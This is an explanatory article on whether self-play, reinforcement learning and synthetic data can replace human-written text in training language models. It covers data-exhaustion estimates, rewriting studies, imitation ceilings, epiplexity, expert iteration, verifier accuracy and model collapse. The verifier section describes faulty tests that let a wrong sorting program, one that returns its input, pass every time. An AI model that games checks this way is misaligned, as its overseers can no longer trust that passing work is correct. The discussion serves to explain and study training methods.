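# Self-play, reinforcement learning and synthetic data as substitutes for human-generated text

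## What human text supplies, and the argument for doing without it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict how a piece of text continues. They got most of their ability from text that people wrote, such as books, websites, forum threads and computer code. Self-play, reinforcement learning and synthetic data give a model other data to learn from. A program can play games against itself, search for proofs that a computer then checks, act in a simulated world, or set itself problems and try to solve them. Some researchers expect this data to overtake human writing as the main source of progress in AI, and a few have founded companies on that expectation. Others think it can only refine what models already learned from human writing.

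### How developers train a language model

Developers build a model in stages, of which *pretraining* uses the most text. They cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Given "The capital of France is", an untrained model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. Wherever the text continues with "Paris", the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "Paris" a little more likely next time. Formally, the procedure minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

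The result is a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may answer, or it may continue with "What is the capital of Spain?" because many web pages are quiz sheets.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

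*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is a central method of post-training. A system acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and changes so that high-reward actions become more likely. Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 eight times and writes 408 in three of them. Those three attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0, and the update raises the probability of the token sequences that led to 408. The rule by which a system picks its actions is called its *policy*. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses. Pretraining fits the model to sentences that somebody else wrote, whereas in RL the model produces the attempts itself and training raises their average reward, so only the problem and the reward come from outside.

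That reward can come from a *verifier*, a procedure that judges whether an output is correct, such as a calculator for 17 × 24, a suite of tests for a computer program, or the rules of the game for a chess move. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes RL with verifiable rewards, which developers use where factual correctness matters, as in maths and code, from RL from human feedback, where people's preferences decide which outputs earn a reward. Developers use human preferences for outputs that no verifier can grade, such as a letter of condolence.

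In *self-play*, copies of a system supply its opponents or problems, so the difficulty rises with its skill. A noughts-and-crosses program that starts with random moves faces an opponent that also moves at random. Once it has learned to block a line of two, its opponent blocks too, and winning requires making two threats at once. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way.

*Synthetic data* is training data that a program or a model produces. It is "derived" if it rewrites human text, as when a model turns an encyclopedia article on volcanoes into twenty quiz questions. It is "generated" if it starts from rules, code or a simulator, as when a short script prints random sums with their answers. Of these two examples, only the quiz contains facts that people wrote down.

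### Four uses of human text

"Without human text" can mean several things, because developers use human text in four ways. It supplies *knowledge*, such as the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia or that aspirin thins the blood. It also supplies a *starting policy*, the model's habits of response before it receives any reward. This matters a good deal for RL, which can only strengthen behaviour that the model shows at least occasionally. People also wrote many of the *tasks* that models practise on, from exam questions to bug reports. Human answer keys, worked solutions and ratings provide the *standard* for judging answers during training.

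A system can drop one of these four uses of human text and keep the others. In a hypothetical case, a developer who wants a model to multiply trains a base model on ten thousand textbook exercises with printed answers. Her approach uses human text in all four ways.

Next she stops using the textbook. A script draws two random numbers, the model attempts the product, and a calculator checks the result. The tasks and the standard for judging answers no longer come from human text, and the script never runs out of problems. But the model still relies on the human text it saw in pretraining. It breaks a long multiplication into partial products because thousands of people did so on web pages, and its starting policy and its understanding of the "×" sign come from human text too.

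She can also remove the starting policy by training *from scratch*, which means starting from randomly initialised weights with no pretraining on human data. This model begins by printing random digits. The product of two two-digit numbers has at most four digits, so a guess is right about once in 10,000 tries. For two four-digit numbers, a guess is right about once in 100 million tries, so the model almost never gets a reward to learn from. She gets round this by starting with single-digit sums, where a random pair of digits is right once in a hundred tries, and working up to harder problems. If this works, she has a model that can multiply and has learned nothing from human writing. But it can't work out what three dozen eggs cost at 30 cents each, because it has never seen the word "dozen" and the script contained no knowledge of that kind.

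The dependence can also return through the grading. Suppose she lets the pretrained model write its own word problems and has a second model, trained on teachers' marks, grade the answers. The grading standard then comes from humans again, even though the tasks no longer do.

(A person wrote the script and the calculator, of course. The four uses concern what a model learns from writing, so a hand-built checker counts here as free of human text.)

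### The argument in five premises

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for moving past human data. David Silver led the AlphaGo work at Google DeepMind. Richard Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor, helped found modern reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. Both have since started companies based on these ideas. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*).

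The essay does not number its steps. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Human text limits what models can do.
2. Data that a model generates itself can carry real learning signal.
3. Training on that data adds new ability to the model.
4. The ability is general, and reaches well beyond the games or problems that produced it.
5. Progress in AI then speeds up.

Premise 1 combines a limit on the supply of human text with a limit on what that text contains. Silver and Sutton hold that developers have already used most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. TheLIMIT on content is separate, because a theorem nobody has proved is in no existing text, however much text there is. An endless supply of good textbooks would remove the shortage but not this second limit. In a WIRED interview cited in Folha de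 Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to go a long way.

Silver and Sutton argue that self-generated data keeps carrying signal (premise 2) only if its source improves along with the learner. They write that any fixed procedure for making synthetic data will soon fall behind. If the multiplication script stops at four-digit numbers, for example, a model that gets all of those right can learn nothing more from it. Their main example of a source that keeps up is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which is written in a language a computer can check. AlphaProof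 began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

So "experience", as they use the word, is narrower than synthetic data. According to the overview of Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed have since called synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep correcting. A simulator built in advance freezes one such approximation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* also reports Sutton's view that generative models imitate well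 but cannot evaluate their own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries.

The essay's evidence for new ability (premise 3) comes largely from games. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play, found strategies new to human players and changed how people play chess and Go.

Silver and Sutton rely most on their reading of history when they argue for generality (premise 4). They divide recent AI into eras, starting with the era of simulation, when RL systems matched or beat people at one closed task after another, each with a single, precisely defined reward. Those methods did not transfer to open-ended problems in the real world. The era of human data brought breadth, because large bodies of text contain examples of a huge range of tasks, but in their view systems lost the capacity to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect the era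 of experience to combine the discovery of the first era with the breadth of the second. Their one theoretical reason is an older hypothesis of theirs that a simple goal in a complex environment may demand a wide variety of skills, so even one reward might produce broad intelligence if a system pursues it well enough. The Decoder's article on the essay, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, named generalisation as perhaps the biggest challenge for RL outside board games and certain maths tasks, especially where answers are not clearly right or wrong.

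Silver and Sutton are more guarded about speed than premise 5 suggests. They expect agents to design and run their own experiments, and so to find new materials, drugs and technologies at an unprecedented pace. But they also point out that physical experience, such as a drug trial, takes time, and that this may slow AI self-improvement. A separate route to faster progress would be to automate the research itself. Kahn interprets Silver's choice of Junhyuk Oh to run reinforcement learning at Ineffable as a sign of this approach, since Oh was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms.

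### What Silver and Sutton mean by experience

Four features set the systems they have in mind apart from a chatbot.

Such an agent would live in a *stream of experience*, which for Silver and Sutton means learning for months or years and pursuing goals on that scale. A chatbot mostly works in short episodes, with little or nothing carried over from one conversation to the next. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep and activity over many months and adjust its advice to the trend. It could also recommend a step that does nothing this week, or even sets the user back a little, if the step helps later. A system that aims only at a good reply within the current conversation can't weigh a short-term setback against a later benefit.

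An agent's *actions and observations would be grounded* in an environment. Exchanging text with a person conveys only limited information, and no animal learns mainly in this way. The essay describes agents that run code, call other software, operate a computer through the same screen and keyboard that people use, and in some cases steer a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory, and that observe the results of these actions.

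*Grounded rewards* come from the consequences of an action. In much current training, an expert decides whether an output is good before anybody has tried it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and argue that it prevents the system from discovering better strategies whose merit the rater fails to see. A grounded reward for a language tutor would be the pupil's exam results, and for a fitness adviser it might combine resting heart rate with hours of sleep. People can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was dry, rather than marking down the recipe on paper. The essay also sketches how users might steer such rewards, which is a question of human oversight.

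The last feature is *planning and reasoning from experience*. Current models reason in human language, partly because developers trained them to imitate human reasoning. Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought, but they worry more that agents will inherit human errors. An agent that had learned to reason from the writings of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of those stages by testing ideas against the world. The essay therefore suggests giving an agent a *world model*, a learned component that predicts the consequences of an action, including reward. The health assistant would predict how recommending a gym would affect the user's heart rate and compare that with the predicted effect of recommending a podcast. It would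 correct the model when a prediction failed.

Silver and Sutton's proposal has a counterpart for each of the four uses of human text. Grounded rewards would replace the standard, and learning to think from experience would, over time, displace the habits in the starting policy. Observation would supply knowledge that no text contains, and the environment would keep presenting new tasks. None of this requires training from scratch. Silver and Sutton describe today's technology as a foundation, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. They expect the amount of experience to far exceed the amount of human data, but this leaves open how much of the human data it starts with a system could do without.

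The main opposing view is that training on self-generated data only refines what a model already learned from human text. On this view, RL makes a model reliably give answers it could already give on some tries, and the knowledge and methods in those answers still came from people.

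## How far human text can carry a model

Premise 1 is that human text is limited in both supply and content. Estimating the supply mostly takes measurement and extrapolation, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has done much of that work. The usual claim about content is that a model that learns by imitating people should end up roughly as good as people. This claim rests on an argument and a few small experiments.

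### When the text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compare the stock of public human-written text with the amount that developers train on. The figures here come from their 2024 revision. They start from Google's index, which they estimate at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds around 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. All of these inputs are uncertain, and the index could plausibly hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages. Varying each input over its range gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

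They adjust this raw figure for quality and repetition. They judge that only 10% to 40% of web text, after duplicates are removed, is good enough to train on. But a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, which they count as multiplying the stock by up to five. If a quarter of the text is good enough and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens become about 380 trillion. In a summary of the revision, under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock at around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

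On the demand side, the largest training sets in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate 10 trillion becomes 400 trillion in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues also made a second projection, from computing power. Training costs about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per token for each of the model's weights, or parameters. A developer gets the most out of a given budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters, D tokens and a budget of C operations, C = 6ND and N = D/20, so

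D = √(20C/6).

A stock of 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens suits a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Averaging the two projections gives a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The stock of human text runs out sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than is efficient because small models are cheaper to run. The stock lasts until 2027 at five times the efficient ratio of tokens to parameters, and only until 2025 at a hundred times. Meta trained Llama 3-70B at ten times the efficient ratio.

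Better filtering could change these dates, because the stock of usable text depends on technique as well as on how much people have written. The first version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, on the assumption that about half of the good data had to be curated material such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate of the stock fivefold, and that models can be trained on repeated text without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

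Still, the date is much less sensitive than the stock. Because demand multiplies every year, an error of a factor of ten in the stock shifts the date by only about two and a half years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from September 2025, kept the stock at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, measured dataset growth at 2.7 times a year, and again concluded that training runs could use up the public text before 2030. Another Epoch AI overview puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the stock is fully used. The same overview has training computation growing roughly fivefold a year, and at that pace a factor of 100 takes just under three years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so this points to 2028 as well. (The agreement is only weak support, since both calculations assume the same stock.)

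Silver and Sutton's version, that developers have already used most of the high-quality data or soon will, is therefore safer in its second half.

Models could still improve after developers had used the whole stock of text. Developers could make models bigger while holding the text fixed, which in Villalobos and colleagues' toy model is worth up to a further 100-fold increase in computing power before the gains level off. They also estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of private text, but using it would gravely violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write enough new text would be impractical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

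Villalobos and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough image or video data to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI later estimated that such data might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, but it would only help if training on it improved useful abilities as much as training on text does, which is uncertain.

Scarcity of text may also have begun to hold back progress before the stock runs out. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that limited high-quality internet text did this in 2025, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. This is a judgement about how progress would have gone with more text, so nobody can check it directly.

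### Rereading and rewriting

The easiest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Villalobos and colleagues take their figures from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that repetition could make up for a cut of as much as 75% in the amount of text. A developer with a quarter of the text she wants can therefore train on it four times. Further passes teach the model less and less. The maximum value of repetition is somewhere between 3 and 15 times that of the original text, and reaching the upper end would take a very wasteful training run.

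Developers can also have a model rewrite the text and then train on the rewritten version, which is derived synthetic data. A forum thread about a leaking boiler might contain one useful paragraph, and a model can turn that into a clean explanation or a list of questions and answers.

To measure what this buys, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was unfiltered web pages. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote some of these pages, either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from no more than keywords or outlines taken from the web, so most of the content came from its own memory. Kang and colleagues then compared the trained models by their loss, the average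 of −log p, on held-out text. For models of a fixed size the loss closely followed the curve

L(D) = B/D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens, B and β describe how quickly more data helps, and E is the loss that no amount of that data would remove. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4%.

Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on raw web text. At the larger data budgets, however, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training on the textbooks alone was notably worse than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two-thirds textbooks remained worse.

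Part of the reason seems to be that some words common in the test texts were rare or missing in the training data, which raised the loss. No single dataset covered everything, but the web had the widest vocabulary. The textbook mixtures also showed patterns that fit theories of model collapse, in which models lose diversity by learning from other models' output.

A leading developer would probably gain less than the speed-up of 5 to 10 times, because the baseline was unfiltered web text, which no leading developer trains on. Synthetic data also looked less favourable when Kang and colleagues extrapolated to models of up to 400 billion parameters than it did for small models.

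DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) has a stronger comparison, though DatologyAI sells data curation and was testing its own product. It trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a blend that included its rewritten documents. The largest model needed only 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text, a 7.7-fold speed-up. Some of that gain must come from choosing good pages to rewrite. The speed-up was 2.7-fold against a strong rival dataset, which Nvidia made by rewriting pages that had also passed a quality filter. This second comparison is better evidence about the effect of rewriting itself.

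The same team asked what a model should write when web text is scarce. Having it continue existing pages was not much better than repeating those pages. Rewriting pages into kinds of text that are rare on the web helped much more. For example, only 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use these models by chatting with them. But even the benefit of adding conversation levelled off quickly as its share of the text rose.

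The improvement seems to come from the rewriter putting facts from the human source into a denser, more convenient form. If the rewriter were passing on its own knowledge, a larger and better-informed one should produce better data, but this mostly doesn't happen. The DatologyAI team saw only marginal gains from rewriters larger than 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion did not reliably help. The DatologyAI team also found that plain summaries of web pages taught a model as much as *Cosmopedia*, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a much larger model had written.

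A model can also learn to write its own study notes. The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder* describes SEAL, a method from MIT in which a model reads a passage, writes down inferences from it, and trains on them. RL then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of notes that improved its performance after training. On a text comprehension task, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 47%, against 33.5% for the comparison method, and its notes worked better than those written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. But the model got worse at earlier passages as it trained on new ones, and testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds, which is very slow compared with ordinary pretraining.

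SEAL's notes contain sentences that no person wrote. If a passage gives the heights of two volcanoes, the model can write down the difference. It can't supply the dates of their last eruptions unless the passage includes them or the model learned them from other human text. It might also make up a date, and nothing in the rewriting would catch the error. Derived data makes explicit what people have written or implied. A model may well learn more from it than from the original text, but the data can't be produced without that text.

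If training sets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, making the stock of human text go ten times as far would delay its exhaustion by only a little over two years. If the training mixture stays two-thirds natural text, the need for natural text grows as fast as the training set.

### Whether imitation stops near human level

Chess programs improved quickly towards human ability and carried on past it at much the same speed. People often argue that other rapidly improving AI systems should do the same, because there is nothing special about human ability. The counterargument is that this doesn't apply to a model whose abilities come from imitating people. Such a model can explain contract law because thousands of lawyers have explained it, and as it gets better at imitating them, its explanations approach the best of theirs. The data contains no better explanations for it to imitate. On this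 view, it is a mistake to extrapolate the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far above human level, at least for pretraining alone.

The mathematics of pretraining gives this some backing. Write p for the true distribution of human text and q for the model's. The average loss then splits into two parts:

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the inherent unpredictability of human text, and KL(p‖q) measures how far the model's distribution q is from the human distribution p. KL(p‖q) is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so a perfectly trained model's output would be indistinguishable from human writing. Such a model would continue a proof at the quality it was given, whether good or bad.

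This limit is narrower than it may sound. A model that imitates all writers knows more than any one of them, and it can work much faster and run as many copies at once. The limit also applies only to what the model learns from its text, such as law or medicine. There is no reason to expect skills that come from the training process itself, such as finding patterns in data, to stop at the human level.

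Predicting text is generally harder than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8,633 is the product of 89 and 97". Its writer could pick the two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read as far as "the product of" has to factorise 8,633 to predict the rest. Similarly, a chemist who reports the yield of a reaction only had to measure it, whereas predicting it requires knowledge of chemistry. A good enough predictor of human text would have to be better than the writers at many things.

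Language models predict the next token of web text better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed web text one token at a time and were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same kind of text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help people much. Seven participants made over 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. People also did worse than small models in a second experiment, which estimated the probabilities they would assign.

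That result shows that training by prediction can keep teaching a model after it predicts as well as a person. It is much weaker evidence that the model's answers will be better than a person's. At the time of the study, the models were far better than people at prediction but still wrote worse code. Some of their lead may be trivial. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, perhaps because people struggle with word fragments or because models have learned how often rare names occur. A model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits what prediction can teach it. It might memorise the factors of 8,633, but training it to predict the factors of 300-digit numbers will not make it able to factorise them.

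### Outplaying the players it learned from

Imitation alone has in one case produced chess play well above the level of the people imitated. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model to continue lists of chess moves, using online games by players rated at most 1,000, who are beginners or slightly better. The model was never rewarded for winning, but it played at a rating of about 1,500.

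The gain depended on the method for picking moves from the model's probabilities. Suppose that in some position each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates the players perfectly learns these probabilities, so if it samples its moves from them, it also plays the good move 40% of the time. More generally, the model learns an average of the players' probabilities, so sampling gives an average result, which cannot beat the best player.

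But one can also sharpen the probabilities first, by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. The number τ is called the *temperature*. At τ = 0.5 this squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the good move and 0.01 for each mistake before rescaling, and the model plays the good move 73% of the time. As τ approaches zero, the model always plays its most probable move, which here is the right one. In effect the players vote, and the vote picks better moves than the individual players do because their good moves coincide while their mistakes are scattered.

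The same example shows the method's limit. If 60% of beginners fall for the same trap, the model at low temperature falls for it every time, and it never plays a brilliant sacrifice that only 2% of them would find. The method also needs players varied enough to make different mistakes. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than they did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

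For written answers, the ceiling in the imitation argument is therefore above the typical writer's level, and closer to what a large group of writers would agree on if their individual mistakes cancelled out. That consensus still repeats any misconception that most people writing about a subject share, and it doesn't help with a theorem that nobody has proved.

Forethought describes a similar limit for training data in general, the "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data available from human experts or from things they have built. Filtering removes data far below the ceiling, and rewriting produces more data close to it. As models improved, companies moved closer to the ceiling by paying for expert work. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for it to train on. To get above the ceiling, someone has to construct data better than any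 that exists, for example by letting a model think for a long time about a problem and training it on the result.

Forethought's essay treats training on data above the human ceiling as harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking an answer are often easier than solving the problem. It counts some RL training as already above the ceiling. It also notes that data in many areas has been close to the ceiling for a while. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which the essay considers plausible, the ceiling may matter less than the argument from imitation implies.

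## How a model can learn from its own output

A theorem from information theory seems to contradict premise 2, that data a model generates itself can carry real learning signal. Suppose W is some fact about the world, X is data that somebody collected about it, and Y is the result of processing X and nothing else. The *data processing inequality* states that

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W),

where I(Y;W), the mutual information, is the number of bits that Y reveals about W. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may make it easier to read, but it can't bring back a digit that the camera failed to record. Now let X be the human text in a model's training set and Y the text that the model goes on to write. Y can't reveal more about the world than X did, so a second model trained on Y alone should end up no better informed than the first.

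For facts that the text neither states nor implies, this settles the matter, as with the eruption dates that SEAL's notes couldn't supply.

But the theorem only covers output computed from X "and nothing else". If a model proposes a new battery electrolyte and a laboratory tests it, the result depends on the world as well as the text, so a model trained on the result can learn something new. A human rater or a checking model trained on other data can also add information.

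The theorem also doesn't account for the amount of computation needed. A 300-digit number fully determines its prime factors, so finding them adds no information in this sense, even if the calculation would take too long for anyone to finish. Likewise, anyone who knows the rules of chess already has all the information needed to determine the best move in every position. Real learners have limited computing power, so a result that somebody else has worked out can be very useful to them.

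### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for learners with limited computing power. Imagine compressing a dataset X into a file with two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the second records the actual data with the help of those probabilities. The second part takes about log₂(1/P(X)) bits, so it gets shorter as the program predicts better. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that makes the expected total length smallest:

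P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }.

The length of this program, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures how much structure a learner with that much time can find. The expected length of the second part is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), which measures how much still looks random to that learner. A million coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives each side a probability of one half predicts them as well as any other program can. The sequence 010101… scores low on both.

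Finzi and colleagues illustrated the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran several rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 makes a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned almost immediately. Rule 30 produced what looked like noise, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produces complex patterns that are partly predictable, and the models kept improving with more computation. The three programs are almost the same length and take the same time to run, but only rule 54 generated data with high epiplexity, so computation alone doesn't make data worth learning from.

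The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and a short program can describe AlphaZero's training method, so by the older measures the finished network contains almost no information beyond the rules and that program. Yet it has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human. Given unlimited time, a short program called minimax could choose the best move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player with limited time needs knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. The computation done in self-play produces this knowledge, which takes far more bits to describe than the rules of chess.

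Even rearranging data can change what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of human chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. Both formats contain the same Shannon information. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the models trained that way had higher epiplexity. After further training, they did no better than the others on chess puzzles but were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

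Epiplexity explains how self-generated data can carry signal, but not how much of it will be useful. It counts all structure, whether or not that structure helps with a given task. Researchers can only estimate epiplexity, for example from the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. The proven results are also modest. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, datasets exist whose epiplexity grows at least logarithmically with their size, but estimates suggest much faster growth for natural data. Web text had higher estimated epiplexity than equal-sized samples of chess games or images.

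### Expert iteration

*Expert iteration* is a general method for turning computation into training data. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced it with the board game Hex. A neural network, the "apprentice", picks a move immediately, while a tree search, the "expert", takes longer because it looks ahead through many continuations. The network learns to imitate the search's moves. The improved network then guides the search towards promising continuations, so the search picks better moves in the next round. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero as using the same cycle.

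With language models, the usual version replaces the tree search with repeated attempts and a verifier:

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem.
2. The verifier judges each attempt.
3. The developer keeps the accepted attempts and throws the rest away.
4. The model trains on the attempts that remain, and the cycle starts again.

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied this to written reasoning. The model reasoned step by step towards an answer, and its reasoning went into the training set only if the answer matched the correct one supplied from outside the model. For problems it got wrong, the model was given the correct answer and tried to write reasoning that led to it. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) notes that the method needs questions with known answers but doesn't need worked solutions.

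The improvement comes entirely from selection. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and the verifier keeps all the correct attempts and no others. The KL divergence between the distribution of kept attempts and the model's original distribution is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, which is how far retraining has to move the model on that problem. If the developer kept a random fifth of the attempts instead, the distribution would stay the same and retraining would not improve the model.

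As with RL, the model must also succeed sometimes. In the *STaR* experiments, GPT-2 was too weak to begin improving, even on arithmetic. Bad reasoning can also enter the training set when answers are easy to guess. On a yes-or-no question, it reaches the right answer about half the time, so a verifier that checks only the answer accepts a lot of it.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

If a solver is right 20% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones. With a verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, the training set has 200 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so it is 96% correct. If the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong answers, 80 get in and the set is only 71% correct.

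On harder problems, the same solver is right only 1% of the time, so 1,000 attempts produce 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers lets in about 10 of them. About half of the training set is then wrong, although the verifier is as accurate as before.

| Share of attempts that are right | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
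| 20% | 71% correct | 96% correct | 99.6% correct |
| 1% | 9% correct | 50% correct | 91% correct |

Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers. To get back to 96% on the hard problems, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 2,500.

Repeating the cycle can make up for some of these errors. Verification multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, where a is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the hard case a/b is 100, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into roughly even odds. A model that copied the resulting training set perfectly would be right about half the time, up from 1%. If the verifier's errors were random, another round would bring the model to about 99%.

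*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar condition for RL with an unreliable verifier. Training improves the model if a − b is positive and makes it worse if negative. As long as the difference is positive, errors mainly slow learning. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the effect of training changed from improvement to decline at zero, as predicted.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports a high tolerance for noise. A model's best average score on unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) was 0.892 with 5% errors in each direction and 0.869 with 30%. At 50%, the verdict is random, and the best score fell to 0.781, roughly what the model could do without useful feedback. Most settings had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

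These results depend on the verifier's errors being random, but many real verifiers make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list, and every test uses a list that is already sorted. A program that returns its input unchanged will always pass. If such programs make up 1% of the wrong attempts on a hard problem, half of the training set is wrong after the first round and still after the tenth, because the faulty programs pass as reliably as the good ones. Harder problems therefore still need stricter verifiers when a verifier consistently accepts certain wrong answers.

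Verifiers also reject right answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that language models used as judges tend to accept incorrect solutions, while rule-based checkers often reject correct ones because they recognise too few ways of writing an answer. If the reference answer is "0.5", a checker might reject "1/2". When the solver is weak, rejecting half the right answers does much less harm than accepting a few percent of the wrong ones. The 96% correct set above would still be 93% correct, though half the size. But if the checker always rejects the same form of answer, the model never learns to use it.

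### Model collapse

Without a verifier, errors build up from one generation of models to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on the unfiltered output of the one before in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare things disappear first. If one document in 1,000 mentions some medieval building technique, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained on that sample can't learn about the technique, so neither can the models trained on its output. Errors also build up because a model may be unable to represent the true distribution and because training may not find the best model available.

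They also proved that if a bell curve is fitted to a sample, then repeatedly refitted to a new sample of the same size drawn from the latest curve, its width shrinks to zero with probability 1, while its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. The data processing inequality would suggest this, since nothing in the loop restores lost information.

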